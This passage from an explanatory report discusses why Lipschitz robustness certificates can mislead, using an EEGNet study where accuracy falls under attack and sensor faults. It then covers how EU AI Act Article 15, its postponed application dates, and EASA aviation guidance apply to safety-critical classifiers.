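| Accuracy | 59.4% | 53.7% | 48.5% | 33.7% | 17.2% | 3.0% |

The check was bound to pass because, if L is a valid upper limit, the outputs can't move further than Lε, however fragile the classifier is. In the two-pixel example, an L2 change of 0.1 can move the pedestrian lead by at most about 0.36, so the classifier would pass the same check. But the lead is only 0.20, and a change of 0.056 is enough to alter the label.

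Bindra also ran a stricter check that was relevant to the label. It certified a correctly classified input only if the correct class led by more than the outputs could move, and it certified no input at any perturbation size above zero. The study is therefore better evidence against reporting the wrong property than against certification itself.

Bindra writes in the abstract that the gap between certificate and accuracy persists across three kinds of classifier. The two besides EEGNet also lost accuracy under attack, but Bindra did not treat them as certified, so their results show only that the fragility is not unique to EEGNet.

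Random faults also caused serious errors. Strong random noise lowered EEGNet's average accuracy to 28.5 percent, and losing sensor channels lowered it to 43.8 percent even in the mildest test. A safety claim for such a device would need to cover ordinary sensor faults even if no attacker could reach the device.

### European requirements as of December 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems should withstand errors and faults, and providers should take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists ways to demonstrate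 compliance, including documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions.

Article 15 sets no acceptable failure rate, epsilon or minimum robust recall for any class, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes robustness to natural changes from robustness to adversarial ones. Levy and Perl present their certificate as evidence of compliance with Article 15, but the certificate could support only the requirement to withstand errors and faults. Showing robustness to adversarial examples would still require attack results or proofs.

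#### Dates of application

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

One reason for the delay was late technical standards. A system that meets the official harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. It covers quality management, so developers still have no harmonised standard for measuring robustness.

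Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, though systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining a network makes the old test results out of date whether or not it legally counts as a significant design change.

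#### Cars and aircraft

Even in 2028, Article 15 won't apply directly to a pedestrian detector in an ordinary car. Vehicle approval and civil aviation laws are in Section B of Annex I, and only a few articles of the Act apply to products under that section. The Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. The provisions that make these changes have applied since 27 July 2026. Levy and Perl's braking example therefore fits the Act less directly than their discussion suggests. A classifier that reads medical scans could come under Article 15 itself, because medical devices are in Section A.

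The 2026 regulation added this duty to several more articles of the civil aviation law. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. A developer should check whether EASA has adopted these proposals before treating them as requirements.

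EASA's guidance includes the second issue of its AI concept paper, from March 2024. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes levels of AI from 0 to 3. Level 0 automates information without any link to decisions, level 1 assists people, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 may act with little or no human intervention in real time. A runway classifier that only warns a pilot about a person ahead would probably be level 1, while one that also brakes under the pilot's supervision would be level 2. Missing the same person could have very different consequences in the two systems, so evidence from the first would not be enough to approve the second.
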